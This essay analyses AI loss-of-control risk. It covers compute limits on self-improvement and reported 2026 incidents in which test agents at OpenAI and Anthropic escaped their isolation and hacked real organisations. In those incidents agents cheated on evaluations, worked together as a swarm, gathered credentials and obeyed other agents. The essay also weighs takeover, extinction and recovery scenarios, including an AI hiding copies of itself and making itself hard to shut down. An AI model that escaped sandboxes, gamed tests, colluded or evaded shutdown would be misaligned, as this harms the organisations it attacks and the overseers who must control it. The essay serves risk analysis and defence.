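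Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption that researchers had no extra computing power. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, he argues, the company had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments as well. He uses a model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45

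To make software progress 2.5 times as fast with the same computing power, the company would need 5.3 times as much labour. If it also doubled the computing power, it would need only three times as much labour. Tadepalli concludes that AI caused less than half of the acceleration. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation, but training compute is not quite the same as computing power for research experiments. The redactions make it hard for outsiders to settle the question.

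Greenblatt's model is also more optimistic about rapid progress than it looks. It has no ceiling, so enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power. The bottleneck formula does have a ceiling. Here is how much faster research would go under each, with computing power fixed and with 55% of the work in the bottleneck formula being labour:

| Increase in labour | Greenblatt's model | Bottleneck formula |
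|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 times | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 times | 45 | 2.2 |

The models differ in how easily labour can replace experiments, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. It is 1 in Greenblatt's model and 0.5 in the bottleneck formula. Their results are almost the same with twice as much labour but differ by a factor of 20 with 1,000 times as much, so a company's experience of modest speed-ups is little evidence of which model is right.

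Researchers can replace some experiments with thought. They can find bugs before a training run, test ideas on smaller models, and stop unpromising runs early. It is unclear how far this can go, since they eventually have to train the large model to see whether it works.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, offers some evidence against the strictest kind of bottleneck. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding had been half of their work, and every piece of code had needed a fixed amount of other work, then even instant coding could only have doubled their output of code. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone had more than doubled what researchers got done, but this rests on the big assumption that the new code was as good as the old. A comment on Kwa's note suggests that people may be using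 the ease of producing code to try more ideas without finding good ones any more often. The note is also about coding and other human work, so it doesn't show how easily either could replace computing power.

There are signs that computing power is already scarce. When OpenAI's new security rules cut the use of its most advanced class of models in August, other projects took up about 85% of the freed capacity within a week, evidently because researchers had plenty of other experiments waiting. However, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A shortage of computing power could slow every project without stopping progress from accelerating.

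Even without a ceiling, self-improvement could fade if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. Suppose each time AI doubles in ability, it supplies twice as much research labour. In Greenblatt's model, that makes research 1.46 times as fast. If each doubling is 1.2 times as hard as the last, it takes 18% less time, so if the first took a year, the tenth would take two months. If each is instead 1.6 times as hard as the last, the tenth would take more than two years. Under the bottleneck formula, research can never go more than 2.2 times as fast, so progress would eventually slow if ideas kept getting harder to find at any steady rate. None of these difficulty figures comes from data, and small changes in them make the difference between an explosion and a slowdown.

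If computing power does limit self-improvement, governments could slow self-improvement by restricting the computing power available for AI research. Tadepalli thinks his result favours such rules, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. An AI system that had escaped such rules would still need chips. It could steal or rent existing ones fairly quickly, but making more would require chip factories, which cost billions of dollars, take years to build and, for now, need people to run them.

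## Whether greater ability would overcome a world that defends itself

People would try to stop an AI system from stealing chips or seizing a factory. Some evidence of how well those people might do comes from the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real organisations during tests, although nobody had meant them to.

### The attacks of summer 2026

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their usual safeguards and tried to cut them off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got out anyway and broke into some of the company's own research systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They were mainly trying to cheat on the test. Agents that should have been working separately shared discoveries and divided up the work, and some called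 themselves a "swarm".

The AIs were much better at hacking than at judging what was worth hacking. Many had found the correct answer days earlier but wrongly believed that the test also checked how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face, which did not improve their scores.

The attack on Hugging Face did little damage. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services, and that there was no evidence they had tampered with public models. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face spotted the intrusion with the help of AI, then used more AI to analyze over 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents.

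The news prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. When signs emerged that the targets were real, the oldest model carried on, the second concluded it was still in a simulation, and the newest eventually stopped. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. But the earliest incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything. Meta disclosed a similar case in early August, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

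These were all deviations by Stix and colleagues' standard, far short of a bounded loss of control. But the defenders' record is mixed, since one target caught the agents before their own developer did, while two others had not noticed them at all.

### The same aims with more ability

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that the small amount of damage should not reassure anyone, because a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could have done catastrophic damage. Writing in September 2026, he worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under common control), perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This would still be a bounded loss on Stix and colleagues' scale, but he expects the possible damage to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without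 the necessary safeguards.

His inference assumes that greater ability would leave the misalignment unchanged, which may not be realistic. During the Hugging Face attack, 93% of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed with each other came from a set that none of the company's models had ever solved. More capable agents would have solved more of them honestly and had less reason to cheat. But developers replace tests that become too easy, so some tasks will probably always give models a reason to cheat. Some of the agents had also stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group, which is how someone would start building a botnet.

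Amodei describes the swarm as a "fanatically devoted collective", a phrase he links to METR's investigation. In OpenAI's own account, however, some agents quit because they thought the hacking was unethical, a few tried to stop others from moving private data, and many got in each other's way. The attack went ahead despite the refusals. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but ran it after another agent told it to. If a more capable swarm were as easy to lead, one determined member could do a lot of harm.

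### Could a swarm take over the internet?

Many security experts doubted the forecast. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reports three objections for the news site Axios:

- The internet consists of many different networks and technologies, so a single takeover is hard to imagine.
- An ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run, but every agent in an AI swarm needs computing power.
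- Companies that sell access to AI models can watch what their customers do and cut them off. Someone using a freely available model avoids this but still has to pay for the computing.

Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Axios that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage, and would only need to break into a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect. This weakens the objection about variety, because very different organisations often buy the same software. Variety also protects less well against an attacker that can easily find a new weakness in each system than against one that relies on a single trick.

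The cost objection depends on how cheap it is to break into networks. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which tested attacks on a simulated company network that experts had designed to be secure, with no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it at a median cost of $168. At that price, breaking into a million such networks would cost $168 million. That is tiny compared with hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and a system that could steal might be able to get that much.

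The third objection seems stronger. OpenAI could stop its agents because they ran on computers it controlled. An AI that had copied itself elsewhere would have escaped that control, but it would still need powerful chips, and the home routers and cameras in ordinary botnets are far too weak to run a leading model. It would have to hide in data centres, where whoever pays for the electricity could notice the extra use. That makes taking over the internet permanently much harder than causing a few days of destruction.

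### Attacking a network that nobody is watching

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The improvement is big, but the AISI network had no active defenders, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had planned. The researchers had also switched off the models' safeguards. The result is good evidence that AI can get past strong security measures when nobody is actively defending the network.

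A guard could make a large difference. Suppose an attack takes 30 steps, and defenders have the same independent chance of noticing each one:

| Chance of noticing each step | Chance that the whole attack goes unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 0% (no defenders) | 100% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 4% |

So an attacker that succeeds every time on an unguarded network might usually set off an alarm on a guarded one. To avoid that, it would have to use fewer steps or hide them better. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, the security company that also worked with Anthropic on the tests that went wrong, suggests that models are getting better at hiding slowly. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting weaknesses, up from 85%. On evasion it scored 52%, up from 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened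 targets, though its standard for "fully hardened" may well be stricter than AISI's.

An alarm is only useful if somebody acts on it in time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed about five hours, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face spread through its systems over a weekend. When OpenAI's staff get one of its most severe alerts, the company now expects them to pause the activity that caused it unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A small company with one part-time technician can't respond that quickly. Many organisations will need automatic defences, and much of that defence will probably be AI.

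Security specialists tend to find these incidents familiar. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its techniques were not, so the usual advice still applies, including isolating whatever runs code, giving each account as little access as possible, and watching for machines that behave oddly. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between this view and that of AI safety researchers, who have largely treated the incidents as a crisis of alignment. The two camps can both be right, since stronger security would have limited the harm and better-behaved agents wouldn't have tried to get past it. But many organisations still don't follow security advice that has existed for decades, so they may not have the defences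 it recommends.

### Whether AI could kill everyone

Attacks on computers can do enormous harm without threatening humanity's survival. In 2025 the research organisation RAND studied whether AI could cause extinction. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by the study's lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes how he worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction if anyone survived.

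| Route | Finding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Very unlikely to cause extinction, even with all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads | People are too numerous and spread out |
| Disease | A plausible extinction threat | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too |
| Geoengineering | Possible with greenhouse gases far stronger than carbon dioxide | The AI would need to make huge amounts despite international monitoring |

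A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. He concludes that causing extinction would be very hard but not impossible.

He also lists four things the AI would have to do: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after the society that supported it had collapsed. Failing at any one would defeat the attempt. These requirements are not independent. If they were, and the AI had a 50% chance of meeting each, it would have only about a 6% chance of meeting all four. But an AI with enough strategic ability to take over chemical plants would probably also be good at recruiting helpers, and if it had enough robots to run the plants, it might be able to run its own power stations too. Greater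 ability could therefore allow it to meet several of the requirements at about the same time. Without such robots, though, an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself.

The Existential Risk Observatory objects that the RAND study focuses on the wrong stage. It argues that an AI already in control would need little technology to kill a population, as past genocides show, and could take centuries if necessary to find people who had isolated themselves. The objection is convincing if the AI has already won, but it leaves open how the AI would win. The RAND study is most useful for that earlier stage, because it shows that even enormous destruction might not remove the opposition.

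### "AI 2027" and Buterin's defences

The best-known story about how an AI might win is "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain wrongly believes it has solved alignment. Its AI gains the government's trust and joins forces with its Chinese counterpart, and the combined system builds a vast robot economy. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases and sends drones after the survivors.

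Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to the AI 2027 scenario in a July 2025 essay, which Kokotajlo (2025) reprinted and discussed in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin's main complaint is that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the best AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-best should be able to install defences such as air filters.

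He thinks cleaner air could reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, fast warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Without any immunity, each person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others. Dividing that by 18 gives at most one, so the outbreak would stop growing. But the result is sensitive to each factor. If people ignored half of the warnings, that factor would fall from 3 to 1.5, and the combined reduction would fall from 18 to 9. Each person who would otherwise infect 15 others would then infect about 1.7, so the outbreak would keep growing. The protections also have to be in place almost everywhere, and Buterin admits that many of them look unrealistic on a short timescale.

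He argues that the defences don't have to work perfectly, because an AI that already held a powerful position would have good reason not to attack if the attack would probably fail even in part. That seems right for an AI that is doing well under the existing arrangement. The argument is less reassuring about an AI that could wait without losing much, because it could use the time to weaken the defences.

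In computer security, Buterin expects defenders to win in the long run. An attacker with a superhuman bug-finder does great damage if nobody else has one, but if everyone does, software developers can find the bugs before they release the program. He adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies couldn't write secure code for critical systems, we should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario assumes. The argument is clever, but it applies to the long run, and hospitals that run ten-year-old software would be exposed for a long time before then.

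Buterin's answer to superhuman persuasion is to give people AI of their own. A minister facing a highly persuasive AI would have a slightly less capable one pointing out its tricks. At first, it might be enough to protect the politicians, officials and engineers who make the most important decisions. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that such tools would arrive in time. In a comment on Buterin's essay, he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AI systems had encouraged.

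Events since then give Buterin some support. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety rules blocked the requests because the rules couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The company then turned to GLM-5.2, a freely available model that it could run on its own computers. Buterin had argued that spreading AI widely could be safer than leaving it to one company, and here the defenders did better because they had another supplier.

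### Who builds the defences

In reply, Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, notes that in the "AI 2027" scenario all of these defences would come from AI, and that the best AI systems are on the same side. If an air filter or a bug-finder would hinder a takeover, those systems could fail to invent it or build a bad one. A mild form of this problem has already appeared. One of OpenAI's responses to the Hugging Face incident was to use its own models to keep testing the barriers that contain its models, which is sensible as long as the models report their findings honestly.

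Tom Davidson thinks people could catch this kind of sabotage. They could ask human experts for the 50 most promising defensive projects, compare these with the AI's own list, and train the AI to stop withholding any good ideas it had left out. Kokotajlo replies that experts rarely agree on which ideas are best. An AI could fund many impressive projects and neglect the few that mattered, and people would argue about whether this was suspicious. Davidson's test would be better at catching an AI that withheld good ideas than one that deliberately funded the wrong projects.

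The danger probably also depends on how easily people can check the product. They can test an air filter by blowing harmless particles through it. A separate program can check a proof that software lacks a certain kind of bug, although Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, expects a superintelligence to exploit flaws in the checking program or in how people understand the result. An AI that warns a minister about manipulation is much harder to check, since the minister would need to know what manipulation it had missed. Buterin's plan is therefore most convincing for disease and least convincing for persuasion.

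All this assumes that no trustworthy AI is close to the lead. Kokotajlo would feel more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of each other and at least one had an aligned system. He fears that defenders six months behind would lose. Davidson disagrees, because factories and weapons take years to build, so a six-month lead in software might not bring much of a lead in robots.

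Good defences might not be enough for the defenders to win. Kokotajlo imagines a France whose power grid no AI can hack. France would still have to defeat the robot armies built in the United States and China if an AI controlled them. He concedes that events would probably be messier than in his scenario.

The AI might gain control of that army without fighting. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) quotes Cotra's account of another route, in which AI agents do more and more of an AI company's work until a rogue swarm controls both the company and the development of later systems. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on those systems. Steckler thinks that taking military power would be much harder than such stories suggest, and that poorly controlled AI in the armed forces is a more immediate danger. Cotra's route depends on armies handing their defences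 to AI from one source, so armies could make it much harder by using several suppliers and keeping people in charge of weapons. They would have to maintain these precautions for years, even while the precautions slowed them down.

### Small forces against large societies

People who expect AI to win often compare it to the Spanish conquerors of the Americas. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. If these cases are a good guide, an AI wouldn't need the millions of copies in Karnofsky's argument, because a small group with better weapons and plans could defeat an empire.

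But tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other peoples fought beside Cortés, many of them because they hated Aztec rule. In June 1520, before most of them had joined him, the Aztecs drove him out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox then killed many people in the city, including the new emperor. Pizarro arrived just after a civil war between two claimants to the Inca throne, and an epidemic had probably killed their father. Even so, an independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572.

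The Spaniards' skill doesn't explain smallpox, which they neither designed nor understood. An AI would have to create an equivalent deliberately, and people who knew about germs could respond in ways that the Aztecs couldn't. Cortés's alliances are a closer parallel, because finding allies took some skill. He learnt who resented whom and made promises based on that. An AI could do the same with rival countries, and it would know far more about them than Cortés knew about Mexico. Its success would still depend on how divided people already were. An AI that offered to help one country against another could therefore be the most dangerous kind.

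We also hear more about the small forces that won than about those that lost. Ferdinand Magellan took about 60 men to fight on the Philippine island of Mactan in 1521 and died there, despite having better weapons than the islanders. In 1896 an Ethiopian army of around 100,000 defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa. Many of the Ethiopians carried modern rifles that Emperor Menelik II had bought from competing European powers, including Italy. Ethiopia is the most encouraging case for Buterin, since the defenders obtained much of the attackers' technology before the fight.

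Unlike the defenders in all these cases, people would at first control everything an AI needs to keep running, whereas the Spaniards could eat Mexican food. But the AI could copy itself, so it would not have to wait for reinforcements as the Spaniards waited for ships from Spain.

### Would AI systems keep each other in check?

Menelik could buy rifles because European powers were competing. Perhaps people could survive among powerful AI systems in a similar way, with each system helping to stop the others from taking over. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Buterin's essay, doubts this. If all the systems are misaligned, he expects them to overthrow humanity together and divide what they win. European powers did something like this at the Berlin conference of 1884–85, where they agreed on rules for dividing up Africa, and their rivalry protected few of the people who lived there.

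Davidson asks why an AI would make a deal only with other AI systems. It could report the plot to people in return for a reward. Suppose n systems plan a takeover that has a probability p of succeeding, and would share the world's resources equally. People offer a share s to the first system that exposes the plot, and each system thinks there is a probability t that they will keep their promise. If it gets nothing when the plot fails or the promise is broken, informing pays when

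s × t > p ÷ n

With a 60% chance of a successful takeover and a 50% chance that people keep their word, the offer has to exceed:

| Number of AI systems in the plot | Share each expects from joining | Offer needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 40% |
| 10 | 6% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.12% |

So a plot among many rivals would be much easier to break than a plot among three. Some systems might also want only modest resources. They would care little about the size of their share and would side with whichever group they trusted more to deliver it. Davidson thinks they might trust people more, because people can make promises through courts and contracts. AI systems plotting to break the law can't do that with each other, and revolutionaries often turn on their allies after they win.

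Finnveden doubts that people would credibly offer a large share of all future resources, and Ruthenis thinks any bargain with a superintelligence would be worthless because people couldn't enforce it. People also might not know which system to believe if two systems, both cleverer than any person, accused each other of plotting. Davidson hopes for evidence that people can understand, such as proof that a system had tried to copy itself to outside computers. Relying on such evidence would work best early, while the systems still made obvious mistakes.

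The calculations also treat the systems as independent. If copies of one model reasoned alike, either all of them would report the plot or none would, so a plot among 1,000 copies might be no easier to expose than one among three separate systems.

OpenAI's agents give a small glimpse of how this might go. They came from more than one model and had different tasks, and nobody told them to cooperate. They did so because they had similar goals, could leave each other messages, and trusted instructions from unfamiliar sources. They didn't have to agree on how to run the world afterwards, which would be much harder. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents. If that works, a swarm should be harder to recruit. Raising the alarm would help people more than refusing to join, and companies could train agents to do that too, by giving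 them a reliable way to reach a person and rewarding the ones that use it.

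## What people would lose and whether they could recover it

Suppose that no agent raises the alarm, the defences fail, and people lose control of a system far more capable than they are. How much they lose then depends on whether the system kills them and whether they can ever regain control. Most of the possibilities fall under four outcomes:

| Outcome | What people lose | For how long |
|---|---|---|
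| Economic damage that people repair | Money, services and probably some lives | Months or years |
| Mass death, then recovery | Perhaps billions of lives, and many institutions and skills | Generations, though the dead are gone for good |
| Survival without power over the future | Any say in what happens to them | Possibly for ever |
| Extinction | Everyone alive, and everyone who would have lived later | For ever |

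Humanity's numbers could recover fairly quickly, but only after people stopped the AI. The world's population grew from four billion in 1974 to eight billion in 2022, so if half of all people died, the survivors might replace them in about 50 years.

Whether mass death or survival without power would be worse depends on how much someone cares about people alive today compared with everyone who might live later. People living comfortably under an AI's rule would be much better off than people dying in a catastrophe. But the survivors of the catastrophe could eventually build whatever future they liked, while the descendants of those under AI rule could not.

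### Would the system kill people?

Ryan Greenblatt tried to put numbers on this in 2025, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He guesses that if misaligned AI seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die on average, and that there would be about a 25% chance of extinction. He counts people as dead if the AI drastically alters or digitises them against their will. He considers three causes:

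| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion after the takeover | 15% | Kills about 30% of people on average |
| A wish to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | Kills about 25% of people on average |

An AI only slightly stronger than humanity would have the most reason to kill people during a takeover, because survivors might sabotage its factories or build a rival AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares asks why an AI would leave "clever antagonists" at its rear. Greenblatt replies, in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, that human coups are surprisingly bloodless, and that if an AI gained power slowly, killing people might only provoke resistance. Critics object that coup leaders avoid massacres because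 they want people left to rule and fear foreign sanctions, and that an AI might have neither concern.

Greenblatt expects a more powerful AI to kill fewer people while taking over, because it could win without killing. This complicates the claim that losing control does more harm as AI becomes more capable. People would be less likely to regain control from a more capable AI, but more of them might survive the takeover.

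After a takeover, people could die even if the AI did not aim to kill them. It might build so many factories and power plants that their heat boiled the oceans, or use living things as raw material. Greenblatt agrees that this would kill everyone if the AI had no reason to spare them. But he thinks sparing them would set the AI back very little. It could move people into shelters, which would probably delay its expansion by less than a month.

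A delay has some cost because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach. If the AI would lose access to everything over about ten billion years, a month's delay would cost it roughly one part in a hundred billion. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that it would care enough to pay a cost that small, and about a 15% chance that caring slightly would still not be enough, for instance because the AI was impatient or racing against rivals. So:

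0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 72%

One objection is that even a billionth of the reachable universe could be a whole galaxy. Suppose an AI values each living person's survival at 1 and each star it can use at 1,000. To this AI, eight billion people are worth as much as eight million stars. A galaxy with 100 billion stars is worth 12,500 times as much, so the AI would let everyone die to get the galaxy. Greenblatt answers that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI sets aside a tiny share of its resources for people, however much it has. Some humans care in this way, but we don't know whether AI would.

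His estimate also relies more on trade than on kindness. Aliens might pay the AI to keep people alive, or it might make "acausal" deals, in which two parties who never meet each act on a prediction of what the other will do. He puts the chance of sufficient kindness at about 50%. Without trade, and with his other figures scaled proportionally, the chance of extinction would rise from 25% to nearly 40%. A commenter on the notes gives no more than a 10–15% chance that the AI would care even slightly, for any reason. I would give the higher extinction figure more weight, because deals with aliens are a weak basis for optimism.

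Yudkowsky and Soares think that even if an AI cared slightly about humans, this would probably not save anyone. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of their book's online supplement, they point out that even keen conservationists might edit child-killing mosquitoes out of nature if they could. An AI with a mild wish to preserve humanity might likewise keep an edited version of humanity that it liked better. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they consider extinction "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival because the AI would use up the Earth for its own purposes.

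Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either few deaths or almost total extinction. People would fight back if the oceans were heating up, he argues, so the AI would have to lose or exterminate them. He gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or nearly everyone, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He concludes that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. That figure follows if the middle group averages 50% and none of the 63% involves a takeover:

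(29 + 4) ÷ 37 ≈ 89%

So the estimate seems to leave out nearly bloodless takeovers. If they made up just 10 of the 63 percentage points, the average would fall to about 70%.

### What could make the loss permanent

Anyone who survived would still have to regain control, and copies of the AI could make that very difficult. If people had an independent 99% chance of finding each of 100 copies, they would have a 37% chance of finding them all. With 1,000 copies, the chance would be 0.004%. Vox points out that leading models already run across several data centres, so stopping a rogue one might mean shutting down large parts of the internet.

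A stored copy of the AI does nothing until it runs on powerful chips, so people could regain control without finding every copy, as long as they could keep checking the data centres. Gruetzemacher thinks rebuilding could begin while the AI was contained but not destroyed, provided the restrictions stayed in place.

Dependence could be a bigger obstacle. Cutting off networks or electricity would hurt the AI, but Gruetzemacher warns that it could also disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. If a country could manage for ten days without its networks, and removing the AI took 30, it would have to reconnect them before the AI was gone. Food reserves, backup power and staff who could run a waterworks by hand would give people more time and make leaders more willing to order a shutdown. People who had gradually handed over their decisions would be worse off, because they might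 no longer have such staff.

An AI with great strategic ability would foresee much of what people might do to regain control. It could study the emergency plans, hide copies of itself in advance and make itself essential to the services people would be most reluctant to switch off. The best countermeasures are therefore ones that work even if the AI knows about them. Gruetzemacher suggests building robots with a hardware check that stops them working unless people regularly renew their permission to operate. An AI that understood the check perfectly might still be unable to forge the permission, though it could try to deceive or bribe the people who grant it.

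### What would help people recover

People would start with physical control of the data centres and power stations, and could refuse to maintain them. Their leverage would depend on how quickly the equipment failed. If 5% of servers failed each year and were not replaced, about half would still work after 13 years. Power stations and cooling systems need attention much sooner, so refusing to run them would be far more effective than refusing to replace servers. Neither refusal would work once the AI had enough capable robots. The number of such robots may therefore be a better guide than the AI's intelligence to whether a loss of control would be permanent.

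Early detection helps because an AI's resources could grow quickly. If it started with ten servers and doubled them every week, it would have 40 after two weeks and more than 10,000 after ten. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), warns that containment may fail if the AI gains significant control over resources before anyone notices. The report found that detection relies on tests and monitoring by AI developers, with little independent checking, and that there are no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. Without a threshold, officials might wait for certainty, and in this example a three-week wait would leave them facing eight times as many servers.

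Governments have begun to prepare. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a Chinese standards committee issued a guide to security emergencies involving generative AI in September 2025. In the United States, RAND has run an exercise four times in which participants played senior national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Such exercises should help officials decide faster, but officials still can't shut down a system unless someone has built a way to do it.

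### Trading instead of fighting

If neither side could be sure of winning, a deal might be better for both. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law makes conflict more likely. An AI system is its developer's property, so the developer can shut it down or retrain it if its goals turn out to be wrong. This gives a misaligned system a reason to resist and people a reason to act first.

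They model this as a game in which each side can either attack, meaning that it tries to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone. The first number in each pair is the payoff to people and the second is the payoff to the AI:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People leave AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one facing the two supermarket chains, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. A contract not to attack would not solve this, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce the contract.

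Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could design a vaccine, for example, in return for computing time to use as it liked. In their model, each deal is worth only 3 to each side, but they can keep making deals, whereas a successful attack ends the game. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

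They leave out discounting, the idea that people and AI might value later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. But if each deal were worth 0.1% less than the one before, the total would never exceed 3,000, however many deals there were. A small chance after each deal that the AI would stop needing people would limit the total in the same way. Peace through trade therefore requires both sides to be patient and to expect the trade to last.

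They would also need some trust, because attacking is still the best response to an attack. If trade is worth T in total, and each side thinks there is a probability p that the other will attack, trading is better only if

(1 − p) × T > 1,000p + 5,000(1 − p)

If T is 10,000, trade is worthwhile unless the chance of an attack is above 83%. If T is 5,100, a 10% chance of an attack is enough to make attacking the better choice. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help by showing the AI that people intended to cooperate.

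### Would people have anything to offer?

Trade could continue even if AI were better than people at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Doing so would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she pays a slower accountant $300 instead. In the same way, an AI that could maintain its servers better than people might still pay people to do it, so that it could use its scarce computer chips for something more valuable.

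This works only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. People can live without advanced chips but not without energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. More generally, work can have some value without paying enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after lorries and tractors arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in the 1910s to about three million by 1960, because most were no longer worth feeding.

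People could also bargain with their ability to make a conflict destructive. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would be better off with any deal that gave each of them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 95%, it could expect 76% and people only 4%. A deal could still leave both sides better off than war, but people might get only slightly more than 4%. That could be plenty if the economy were 100 times its present size. But if the AI were certain to win and the war would destroy nothing, it would have no reason to offer people anything.

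Salib and Goldstein admit that rights would make no difference with systems that powerful: "We are dead either way." Their proposal is mainly for AI of roughly human ability, but the right to own property could help even such a system become strong enough that it no longer needed the deal. They suggest that AI should lose its rights if it uses its wealth to become more dangerous to people, but this would get harder to enforce as the AI became more capable. Trade could reduce the danger in the meantime, but it would not protect people from a system that had far surpassed them and had no goal of sharing with them.

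### Being ruled by AI

Some people think AI might govern better than humans do. In *Manny's review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a discussion on Goodreads, Manny would welcome a superintelligence as something close to a world dictator, "at least for a while", because people have made such terrible decisions that they could easily destroy themselves. A competent ruler that wanted people to flourish might prevent wars and cure diseases, and many people might gladly give up their political power in return. But if they later wanted that power back, nobody could force the superintelligence to step down.

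Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the AI's goals might have little to do with human welfare, and that even goals close to ours could turn out badly. They give three examples, which they intend as illustrations rather than predictions. An AI that shared every human value except the love of novelty might make people repeat the same perfect day forever. An AI that faithfully applied the values of the 2020s might stop people from ever improving on them. An AI that cared about all living things equally might build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth.

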